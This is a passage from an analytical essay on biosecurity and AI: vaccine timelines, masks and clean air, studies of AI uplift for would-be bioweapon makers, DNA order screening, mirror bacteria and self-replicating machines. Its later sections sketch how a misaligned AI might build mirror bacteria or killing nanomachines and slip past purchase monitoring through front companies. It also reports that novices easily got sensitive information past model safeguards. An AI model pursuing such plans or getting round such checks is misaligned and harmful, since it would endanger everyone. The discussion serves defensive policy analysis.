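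| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days after the design |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna finalizes the design | January 13 | 0 |
| Moderna completes the first batch for trials | February 7 | 25 |
| First volunteer gets a dose | March 16 | 63 |
| Large trial begins | July 27 | 196 |
| Moderna reports 94 percent efficacy and applies for authorization | November 30 | 322 |
| US regulators authorize the vaccine | December 18 | 340 |

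Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days between the sequence and the authorization, so an AI that did this instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of the time. The design was quick partly because Kizzmekia Corbett and other researchers had, according to Drug Discovery and Development, spent years studying the spike protein of MERS, a related virus, and already knew how to make a good vaccine from it. With an unfamiliar pathogen, that research would still have to be done, and AI might shorten it a great deal.

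AI could also have shortened the four months Moderna spent checking doses, recruiting hospitals and preparing paperwork between the first volunteer and the large trial. The large trial is harder to speed up. Volunteers got their second injection four weeks after the first, and regulators wanted at least half of them to be followed for two months after that. Those two waits add up to about 88 days, so if the first batch had gone straight into a large trial on day 25, with no other delays, authorization could have come on about day 113. A smarter AI would not make the volunteers' bodies respond sooner, though regulators could choose to accept the risk of a shorter follow-up in an emergency.

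A trial also has to wait until enough volunteers fall ill. Moderna's trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. By the final analysis, 196 had caught COVID-19, 185 of them in the placebo group. The faster a disease spreads, the sooner a trial produces a result, but by then more people outside the trial have caught it too.

Manufacturing caused the next delay. Shortages of raw materials forced Pfizer and BioNTech to halve their forecast for 2020 to 50 million doses, PMI reports, enough to give two doses each to about 0.3 percent of humanity. AI-designed medicines will face similar limits. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that no single laboratory can supply the testing, manufacturing and emergency infrastructure they need, and that governments have to build it.

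By November 2021, 22 months after Moderna designed its vaccine, about half the world's population had received a first dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. The United States had plenty of vaccine by then, but about a quarter of its population was still unvaccinated at the end of the year. Some were children under five, who were not yet eligible, but many were adults who had chosen not to be vaccinated.

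### What an outbreak can do in a hundred days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants the world to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly infections double. The table starts with one case and assumes nothing slows the spread.

| Doubling time | Infections after 30 days | After 60 days | After 100 days | Days until infections pass the world's population |
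|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,000 | 1 million | more than everyone alive | 99 |
| 7 days | 20 | 380 | 20,000 | 231 |
| 14 days | 4 | 20 | 140 | 462 |

A vaccine that is ready on day 100 can still prevent nearly all the harm if infections double every seven days, but if they double every three days, it arrives too late to protect anyone. A vaccine that takes 340 days, as Moderna's did, is too late in both cases.

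No real outbreak follows these curves to the end, because people become immune and frightened people stay at home. In early 2020, COVID-19 infections doubled about every three days in many cities until lockdowns and caution slowed the spread. This allowed time to develop a vaccine, but at an enormous economic cost. A deadlier disease would frighten people into staying at home sooner, but they would include people who run power stations and deliver food.

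Intelligence has a limited effect on these early weeks. If AI shortened vaccine development from 340 days to 170, an outbreak that doubled every three days would still have run its course more than two months before the vaccine was ready. Slowing the spread helps much more than halving the development time.

### Barriers that work against an unknown pathogen

Suppose each infected person infects three others within five days. Infections then double about every three days, and there are 20 rounds of infection in 100 days. The next table shows the effect of masks, clean air or other measures that stop a given share of those infections. The numbers are illustrative.

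| Share of infections stopped | People each case infects | New infections in the 20th round |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3,300 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.75 | almost certainly none |

An outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so the defender doesn't have to stop every infection, and two mediocre barriers can be enough. If masks stop half of all infections and clean air stops half of the rest, together they stop 75 percent. In software, by contrast, an attacker who needs only one hole would still get in after the defender closed 75 percent of them.

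In 2003, health workers contained SARS, a relative of COVID-19, at about 8,000 cases without a vaccine. They isolated patients and traced their contacts, which worked because people with SARS mostly became infectious only after they felt ill. COVID-19 also spread from people with no symptoms, so isolating the sick was not enough. Barriers that operate all the time don't depend on knowing who is infected or which pathogen they carry.

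Masks are the cheapest such barrier. To meet the American standard, an N95 respirator, which fits closely to the face, must filter out at least 95 percent of test particles in a laboratory. The benefit across a population is smaller because many people wear masks badly or not at all. In a trial covering 600 villages in Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks and gave them away. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed COVID-19 with symptoms fell by about a tenth. But the masks were cloth and surgical ones, which fit loosely, and more than half of the villagers still wore none. The trial is therefore good evidence of what a mask campaign achieves in an ordinary pandemic, but weaker evidence of what respirators would do if people feared for their lives.

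Cleaning indoor air requires people to do less. If a filter or better ventilation raises a room's air changes from one an hour to five, the level American health authorities recommend, the concentration of airborne particles from an infected person's breath falls by about 80 percent. A portable filter made from a household fan and furnace filters costs less than $100. But cleaner air does little to protect someone talking face to face with an infected person.

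Germicidal light can clean air much faster, by damaging the genetic material and proteins of airborne microbes. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 percent of susceptible children in Philadelphia classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54 percent in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much weaker effects, possibly because the children also met on buses and at home. Older lamps have to shine above people's heads to protect their eyes and skin. Newer "far-UVC" lamps use a wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine on an occupied room. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, far-UVC lamps removed about 98 percent of airborne bacteria within five minutes, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. No large trial has yet shown how many infections these lamps prevent, and they are still expensive and rare.

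The main problem has been small stockpiles. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government's emergency stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought the country might need in a year. The government had handed out 85 million N95s from it during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. China made about half the world's masks and kept most of its production at home in the first weeks. If a reusable respirator costs $30, buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. An AI company could afford this and wouldn't need anyone's permission, but it would still have to deliver the respirators before an outbreak and teach workers to fit them properly.

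Filters and lamps take more work because they have to be installed in millions of schools, offices and buses that the leader doesn't own. Like the water company with the old controller, the owners pay for the equipment while most of the benefit goes to other people. Building codes could require clean air, as they require clean water, but replacing the equipment in existing buildings would take many years.

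Early detection makes every other measure more effective. If the authorities notice an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of a million, they gain about ten doublings, which is 30 days if infections double every three days and 70 days if they double every seven. Hospitals notice diseases that make people ill quickly, but HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS. Testing sewage can reveal infections that patients and doctors have missed. A study by St-Onge and colleagues, cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), modeled the testing of wastewater from aircraft and found that 10 to 20 well-chosen airports could provide useful early warning worldwide. Governments would still have to act on the warning, perhaps by closing schools before the disease has killed anyone.

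### How much AI helps people who want to make a pathogen

OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94 percent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models that year with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

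But a good exam score doesn't show that a novice can use the knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices worked on hard biology problems at a computer, some with several AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

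A laboratory study gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with almost no lab experience in a fully equipped lab for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 models, without the filters that usually block dangerous questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available toward the end. The tasks used harmless materials but required skills that someone making a virus would need.

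| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further in almost every stage of the work.

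So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. But a real attacker would also have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention and combine the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

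The obvious explanation for the failures is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing experiments, and it is supported by both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, also found from participants' conversations that the 2025 models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better answers to the same kinds of question. Unlike a lack of practical skill, bad advice stops being a barrier as models improve. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, warns against relying on inexperience to stop attackers at all.

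Nobody has published a laboratory trial of this size with the models of late 2026, so the best recent evidence comes from developers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical education who wants to produce a known weapon. Anthropic judges that the model can't yet replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

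Biologists who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, which means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced original ideas, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew the subject caught such mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. This suggests that for now AI increases the danger from trained scientists more than the danger from amateurs. In June, Anthropic had already concluded that the previous model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

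OpenAI's September tests of GPT-6 Astra had similar results. The model scored 48 percent on a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, where a strong expert scored about 36 percent. On four harder tests, which involved predicting how proteins and viruses behave, it scored below the thresholds OpenAI uses as rough signs of its highest danger level. OpenAI chose those thresholds with the help of outside experts and expects to revise them, so they give little indication of how far away the danger is.

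Specialized AI tools for biology are a concern, as are general-purpose chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 23 percent of the best-performing biology tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60 percent of those were fully open source. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent of 375 tools. A leader can't recall a tool that people have already downloaded, just as it can't recall open-weight models that can hack.

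Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists who had been using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder complains that no law required Anthropic to block them, and that American rules on risky research and the sale of DNA leave gaps.

### How much AI helps defenders

In one of Anthropic's exercises, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams had specialists in plant disease. They scored slightly higher than the others, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

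If AI can stand in for scarce specialists in this way, many more laboratories could work on a defense in an emergency. But the teams only produced plans and didn't have to breed the plants. An attacker also has to carry out a plan, but needs to make one thing work once, while a defender has to make a safe product for billions of people. AI planning therefore helps the defender less than the attacker unless factories, trials and deliveries speed up too.

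Defenders can use the strongest models with fewer safeguards through programs for vetted users, and they can start before an emergency. A leader could have its AI study each major family of viruses now, and could take a trial vaccine for each family through early safety tests. Once an outbreak began, scientists would only have to adapt the closest vaccine.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Most of the large companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is one of the few ways a small number of businesses can block many attackers.

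Screening software looked for sequences similar to known threats, but AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different while it may still work the same way. In a Microsoft-led project, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested the software with AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, without making any of the proteins. The software missed many of the designs. After its developers upgraded it, it caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

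The team published its results in 2025, about two years after it began, and restricted access to the most sensitive details. By then the fix was in use. Anthropic later attempted the same kind of hardening for software, but the team's effort went more smoothly because a few developers could protect most of the market. The defense is still partial, given the remaining 3 percent, and better design tools will require further upgrades. Models have also improved at getting around screening in tests, although Anthropic and SecureBio both doubt that models with high scores would succeed in a laboratory.

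DNA companies that don't screen orders are a bigger gap, since an attacker needs only one of them. A law requiring screening could close that gap within a country at little cost to honest companies. But screening abroad depends on other governments, and a state can make its own DNA. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis which argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state program, which other states have to deter.

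### Whether preparation can reverse the balance

Biology probably favors offense today. A contagious pathogen multiplies without further effort by the attacker, while the defender has to protect people one at a time. The attacker can prepare in secret for years, but the defender can't make a specific vaccine until it identifies the pathogen. It may be impossible to prove who was responsible, which weakens deterrence, and a misaligned AI would not be at risk of infection itself.

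The history of biological weapons is more reassuring than this argument implies. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried several times to attack people with biological agents and failed. States that built large biological arsenals mostly did not use them, partly because an epidemic could spread to their own people. But AI could correct the kind of technical mistakes that made the cult's attacks fail, and the risk of an epidemic spreading to its own members would not deter a group that wants everyone to die.

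The case for defense rests on physical barriers such as filters and respirators, which block particles regardless of the pathogen's genes. Redesigning a pathogen to evade a vaccine therefore does not help it get past a respirator. The defender also needs only to reduce spread until each case causes, on average, fewer than one new infection. That threshold is well short of perfect protection and is a form of the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

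A rich country could afford protection against a pandemic even if it cost far more than the attack. Suppose a follower could start a pandemic for $10 million and the country had to spend $100 billion on respirators, clean air and detection to stop it. Defense would cost 10,000 times as much as offense, but $100 billion is about a third of one percent of what the United States produces in a year. In the original argument, the leader needs a separate defense against each follower, so many followers could bankrupt it. They could not do so here because the same equipment works against all of them, though several outbreaks at once would strain hospitals and laboratories.

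A prepared society could therefore be secure against most pandemics even if attacks stayed far cheaper than defenses. But the barriers work best against infections that spread between people through the air. They do much less against those that spread through insects, food or water, for which there are older defenses such as pest control and sanitation. Some organisms, such as mirror bacteria, might also survive in soil and water and evade immune systems altogether.

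### Whether one country can protect itself

New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, locked down, and eliminated COVID-19 within months. It had recorded only about 50 deaths from the disease by the end of 2021, when most adults had been vaccinated. It is a remote island country that grows more food than it eats, advantages that few countries share. It also got its vaccine from abroad. Pfizer's vaccine needed 280 materials from suppliers in 19 countries, so even a large country might struggle to make a vaccine alone while the rest of the world was in chaos.

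Good barriers to transmission within a country make its border controls less important. If each case in the country infects 0.75 others on average, a traveler who arrives infected starts a chain of cases that soon dies out. The average chain, including the traveler, has 1 / (1 − 0.75), or four, cases. A hundred infected arrivals a day would lead to about 400 cases a day, which could be a serious burden if the disease is deadly but would not grow into an epidemic. If each case infects 1.5 others, a single missed traveler can start an epidemic.

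A leader could therefore protect its own country from most of the harm without controlling what followers do, if the equipment was in place and people used it. The country would also need enough food, medicine and spare parts to last until trade recovered. To prevent an attack from killing a large share of humanity, the leader would have to help equip other countries too, including those that could not afford vaccines in 2021. Respirators are a good place to start because they are cheap, they keep for years, and a government that distrusts the leader's AI can test one itself.

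## Mirror bacteria and self-replicating machines

Masks and clean air can end an outbreak that passes between people, but they protect much less against something that multiplies outdoors, in soil, rivers and wild animals. Mirror bacteria and tiny self-replicating machines might do that. Nobody has made either, but each might defeat every defense once it was loose.

### What mirror bacteria are

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Every known organism makes its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Its molecules would fit one another as well as an ordinary bacterium's do, so it could feed and divide. But they would fit badly with the molecules of other organisms, including those that immune systems use to recognize infections.

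Evolution cannot produce a mirror bacterium, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once. A laboratory might be able to make one. Chemists can already make mirror versions of large proteins and of DNA strands thousands of units long, and other scientists are trying to build an ordinary living cell from nonliving parts. Success in both fields would provide most of what is needed to make a mirror bacterium. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) gives the same range of years. A follower with much better AI than today's might need less time, though it would still have to do the laboratory work.

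### Why scientists warned against making them

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Mirror bacteria could find food. Many common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no left or right form, and these are plentiful in nature and inside animals.
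2. Immune systems might barely respond. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the process by which immune cells cut up foreign proteins to identify them, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
3. Many species could therefore catch them. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply without any of the special adaptations that ordinary pathogens need for each host.
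4. Little would keep their numbers down outdoors. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

Adamala and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They do not say this would probably happen, although some headlines about their conclusion are less cautious.

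They also considered possible defenses. A laboratory could make the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but the bacteria might evolve to live without it, and anyone who obtained them could engineer them to do so. After an escape, defenders might use mirror antibiotics, resistant crops or mirror phages. Adamala and colleagues think these measures could protect some people and places but not stop the spread, because nobody could apply them throughout the world's ecosystems.

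Regrowth makes clearing mirror bacteria from the environment harder than treating patients. If a treatment killed 99.9 percent of the mirror bacteria in a valley and the survivors doubled once a day, the population would return to its old size in ten days. Unlike an outbreak that needs people to carry it, the bacteria would not die out by themselves unless nearly all of them had been killed.

The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly says that a few existing antibiotics might work against mirror bacteria, and that scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people. It adds that doing the same for every affected species would likely be impossible.

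### How strong the objections are

Some scientists think the warning goes too far. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that the evidence for immune evasion is weak. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Perrin adds that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily, and that drug-resistant pathogens are a greater danger. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, points out in Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) that nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would be stable or competitive outside a laboratory.

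The evidence on immunity is mixed, since some mirror molecules trigger a response and others don't, and no experiment has used a whole mirror bacterium. In *Danger in the mirror*, the science editor Tom Ireland (2026) mentions another reason for doubt: the sugars immune systems use to tell "self" from "non-self" already vary in handedness between species. Perrin's position looks weaker on antibiotics. Ireland cites computer simulations in which few existing drugs would be effective, and even excellent antibiotics that saved patients would not save forests or insects. The objections therefore cast more doubt on whether mirror bacteria would kill most people than on whether they could do lasting damage to ecosystems and farming.

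Researchers can answer some of these questions without creating mirror bacteria. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants for experiments on how immune systems and antibiotics interact with isolated mirror molecules.

### A restriction that most researchers accept

Mirror bacteria offer very little benefit for their risk. They could make mirror molecules for medicines, but chemists can make those molecules without the bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning, told BBC Science Focus that this makes the debate easier than most, because the molecules are useful and not very dangerous, and little would be gained by making the dangerous bacteria. A person can therefore think Perrin is probably right and still oppose making the bacteria.

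Adamala and colleagues recommend against doing or funding research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They want no new limits on most other work with mirror molecules or on most efforts to build ordinary cells.

Several institutions have since taken similar positions. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have ruled out paying for it, whereas in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international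 guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

None of this is a binding ban. In February, Ireland found no sign of a moratorium by the major scientific bodies, and Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Many see building a mirror ribosome, which would assemble a mirror cell's proteins, as the key step. Some would forbid it, while others want to use the ribosome to make medicines outside any cell. Oehm wants the limit set well short of a working bacterium, so that someone who goes slightly past it does not endanger the world.

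The researchers faced a threat they considered impossible to defend against, and they agreed that the people able to create it should refrain from doing so. This response fits neither branch of the original argument, since it didn't involve hardening the world's farms and forests or threatening or sabotaging a laboratory. The agreement also restricts one kind of experiment rather than everyone who might someday be able to perform it. A leader that could get followers to accept similarly narrow limits would have less reason to stop them from having capable AI at all.

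Talks on controlling nuclear weapons began late. Governments resolved in January 1946 to set up a UN commission on atomic energy, after the United States had already bombed two cities, but many countries did not want to give up the option of a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The restraint has not had a hard test, however. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria don't believe anyone is now trying to make them, but nobody could succeed yet, so researchers have given up little beyond some grants. AI, by contrast, is already here, useful and profitable. Restraint over mirror life is good evidence that rivals can agree to give up something worthless to all of them, but not that they would give up something they want.

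### Whether restraint would bind a misaligned AI

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) identify three groups who might try to create mirror life even if others refrain: those who don't believe the warnings, those who think they can control the risks, and those who think mirror life could serve as a controllable weapon. All three would be making a mistake if the warnings are right, so better evidence might change their minds. A state would also gain little by creating mirror bacteria first. Unlike an atomic bomb, which helps a state deter a rival from using one, its own mirror bacteria would do nothing to keep a rival's out of its fields.

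Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend nearly the opposite of preemption. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work openly with China. They warn that excluding competitors could provoke a race.

Agreements like this can still fail between states. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons program for years. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early signs of a mirror-life project, so other governments might learn of one too late.

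By contrast, the warning might give a misaligned AI no reason to hold back. It would have such a reason only while it still needed human workers and cared about its own survival. Otherwise, better evidence of the danger would make mirror bacteria more attractive to it as a weapon.

Controls on laboratories and materials are useful here because they don't depend on the AI's motives. An AI without robots needs people to carry out the work, and most would refuse if they understood it. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the units and short strands that chemists use to make mirror DNA. BBC Science Focus describes another proposal, which would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but nothing resembling a whole genome. Laboratories that do experiments for remote customers could apply the same limits.

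Repeated checks favor the defender, since the attacker has to get past all of them. If the project needs five monitored purchases and each has a 30 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that all five go unnoticed is about 17 percent. If the AI uses front companies that reduce the chance of an alert to 10 percent per purchase, the chance of going unnoticed rises to about 59 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the alerts are independent and that someone acts on them.

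The controls would weaken over time. The UN board warned in March that scientists had already made several basic mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could let more people make the rest. An AI with its own chemical plant would not have to buy anything. Controls can therefore delay a misaligned follower, perhaps for years, but they can't replace an effort to keep it from gaining control of laboratories and factories.

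### Machines that copy themselves

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler popularized both the fear of "gray goo" and the name. Gray goo would consist of machines, each perhaps the size of a bacterium, that make copies of themselves from whatever material they find around them.

*AGI Ruin* describes two uses of self-replicating machines. In one, a misaligned AI releases machines that live on air and sunlight, spread through the atmosphere, enter everyone's blood and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky presents this as a minimum, since a smarter AI might find something better. In the other, an aligned AI uses nanomachines to carry out the pivotal act of burning the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky argues against choosing that act partly because the nanomachines would have to work in a complicated open environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align.

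In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas examined how basic physics limits the speed at which these machines could consume all living things. They would need energy, the right chemical elements and time to travel, and they would give off heat. Freitas assumed that they would use about 100 megajoules of energy to convert each kilogram of material. At a pace slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would take about 20 months. Going faster would make them hotter and easier to notice.

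Earth has about 10^15 kilograms of living matter, not counting water, so converting all of it would release roughly 10^23 joules. Spread over 20 months, that is about 100 times the power humanity uses.

Heat is a less useful warning early on, when the machines would be easiest to stop. The next table applies Freitas's figure to one tonne of machines.

| Time the machines take to double | Heat from one tonne | Time until they equal the mass of all living things |
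|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19 megawatts | 40 hours |
| 1 day | 800 kilowatts | 40 days |
| 10 days | 80 kilowatts | 13 months |

The fastest machines would overheat long before they finished, and a satellite might easily spot them while they were still few. The slowest would give off little more heat than a few cars. Defenders would have to find them by sampling soil and water, but would then have a year to respond rather than a day. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every case he studied early enough, and recommended watching the whole planet with infrared satellites. He also called for an immediate moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, similar to the restriction scientists now propose for mirror bacteria.

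Freitas's limit applies to machines that eat the biosphere, but the machines Yudkowsky describes would only have to kill people. Suppose a microgram were enough to kill one person, and only one machine in a million reached anyone. Killing eight billion people would take 8,000 tonnes of machines. If they grew over a month, they would release about 300 megawatts of heat on average, as much as one medium-sized power station, though spread around the world. Infrared satellites would probably miss that.

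Nobody knows whether such machines could be built. Bacteria show that something tiny can copy itself from simple materials, but not that a machine made of harder stuff could do it faster or survive in the open while doing so. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in a 2003 exchange with Drexler that machines could not place atoms as freely as Drexler's designs required. The US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, accuracy or efficiency such manufacturing would reach. A superintelligent AI might settle the question, but it could not build the machines if chemistry ruled them out.

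Drexler came to think that free-living replicators were unnecessary. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler describe factories of molecular machinery fixed in place. A factory could make the parts of another factory, so production could still grow very quickly, but the machines inside could not move around, run on natural materials or evolve. If one fell out, it could not work on its own, any more than a robot arm detached from a car plant could. A machine that could survive outdoors would be harder to design and worse at making products.

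This makes an accident unlikely, because nobody would build a free replicator by mistake or for profit. Phoenix and Drexler think governments can and should prohibit them, and should worry more about the ordinary weapons that such factories could make in large numbers. As with mirror molecules and mirror bacteria, a ban would cost industry almost nothing, but it would not deter a misaligned AI that wanted a replicator because it destroys things.

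### Comparing the two threats

| | Mirror bacteria | Self-replicating machines |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Ordinary bacteria show that the basic design works | No working example, and possibly no workable design |
| Speed of growth | At best about that of ordinary bacteria | Unknown, but heat limits how fast they could consume the biosphere |
| How defenders might detect them | Unexplained infections, or tests for mirror molecules | Infrared satellites if they grow fast, otherwise sampling |
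| Defense that works locally | Clean rooms, new drugs, protected crops | Sealed shelters, perhaps |
| Defense that might work everywhere | Mirror phages, which would probably not be enough | An "active shield" |

Mirror bacteria deserve more concern for now than self-replicating machines, because scientists would only have to reverse a design that already works. They would also be hard to find, because standard genetic tests use natural enzymes, which can't copy mirror DNA. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a proposed test in which fluorescent probes would make a sample emit light that twists one way for ordinary molecules and the other way for mirror ones. British researchers published the idea in 2026 but have not yet tried it, even on ordinary cells.

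### Defenses that have to spread

Most hardening affects only the place where it is installed, so a hospital can install a filter without affecting anyone in a neighboring country. But a defense against a threat that multiplies outdoors may also have to multiply and spread, so whoever releases it would be making that choice for everyone.

Mirror phages would do this by entering mirror bacteria, copying themselves and bursting out to infect others. As they killed bacteria, they would have fewer left to infect, so some bacteria would probably survive, just as ordinary phages have never wiped out ordinary bacteria. According to the technical report behind the *Science* warning, which Hanks quotes, phages would likely reduce the bacteria's peak numbers but have little realistic prospect of averting the harm. Because phages reproduce only inside a host, defenders also could not grow or fully test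 mirror phages without first making mirror bacteria.

The counterpart for machines is Drexler's "active shield" from 1986, a worldwide network of devices that would detect hostile replicators and destroy them. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, think such a shield is much more achievable than preventing every attack. Prevention would mean monitoring small laboratories everywhere, and governments have failed to stop even the drug trade. But in their version the devices also monitor one another and disable any that misbehave, so the network would hold a monopoly of force.

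If a government found another country's machines in its air, and those machines could act on their own and destroy things, it could hardly tell the shield from an invasion. Peterson and colleagues therefore want an open design that anyone can inspect, and they want many countries to commit to releasing the shield at the same time. They expect engineers to be able to simulate the shield well before anyone can build it, which would give governments time to examine it and negotiate.

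People have released things that spread without the consent of everyone affected. In 1952 a retired doctor in France infected two wild rabbits with the myxoma virus to clear rabbits from his estate. Within a few years the virus had killed most of the rabbits in France and reached Britain, which pleased many farmers and angered hunters. A leader facing a real outbreak of mirror bacteria or hostile machines might have to decide for the whole world, within days, whether to release a defense that spreads. If it had agreed beforehand with other governments on the design and the conditions for release, they would at least know what it was doing. The defense would still spread into the soil and air of a follower that refused to sign the agreement.

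## Drones in Ukraine and the prospect of robot armies

Unlike bacteria, which copy themselves, drones have to be built in factories, so drone warfare depends on money and industry as well as technology. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence about it, because both sides build cheap drones in enormous numbers and redesign them every few months.

A human pilot still steers most of these weapons by watching video from the drone's camera. Some can fly the last stretch on their own, so they can keep going when jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

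### Why drones help the defender at the front

In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, estimated that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Yet the front moved slowly. Russia took roughly 5,000 square kilometers that year, less than 1 percent of Ukraine.

Russia's economy is about ten times the size of Ukraine's, but in 2024 Russia spent only a little more than twice as much on its military, and Ukraine also received tens of billions of dollars in military aid. Russia's slow progress therefore fits an old rule of thumb, cited by Garfinkel and Dafoe in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at one point to break through there.

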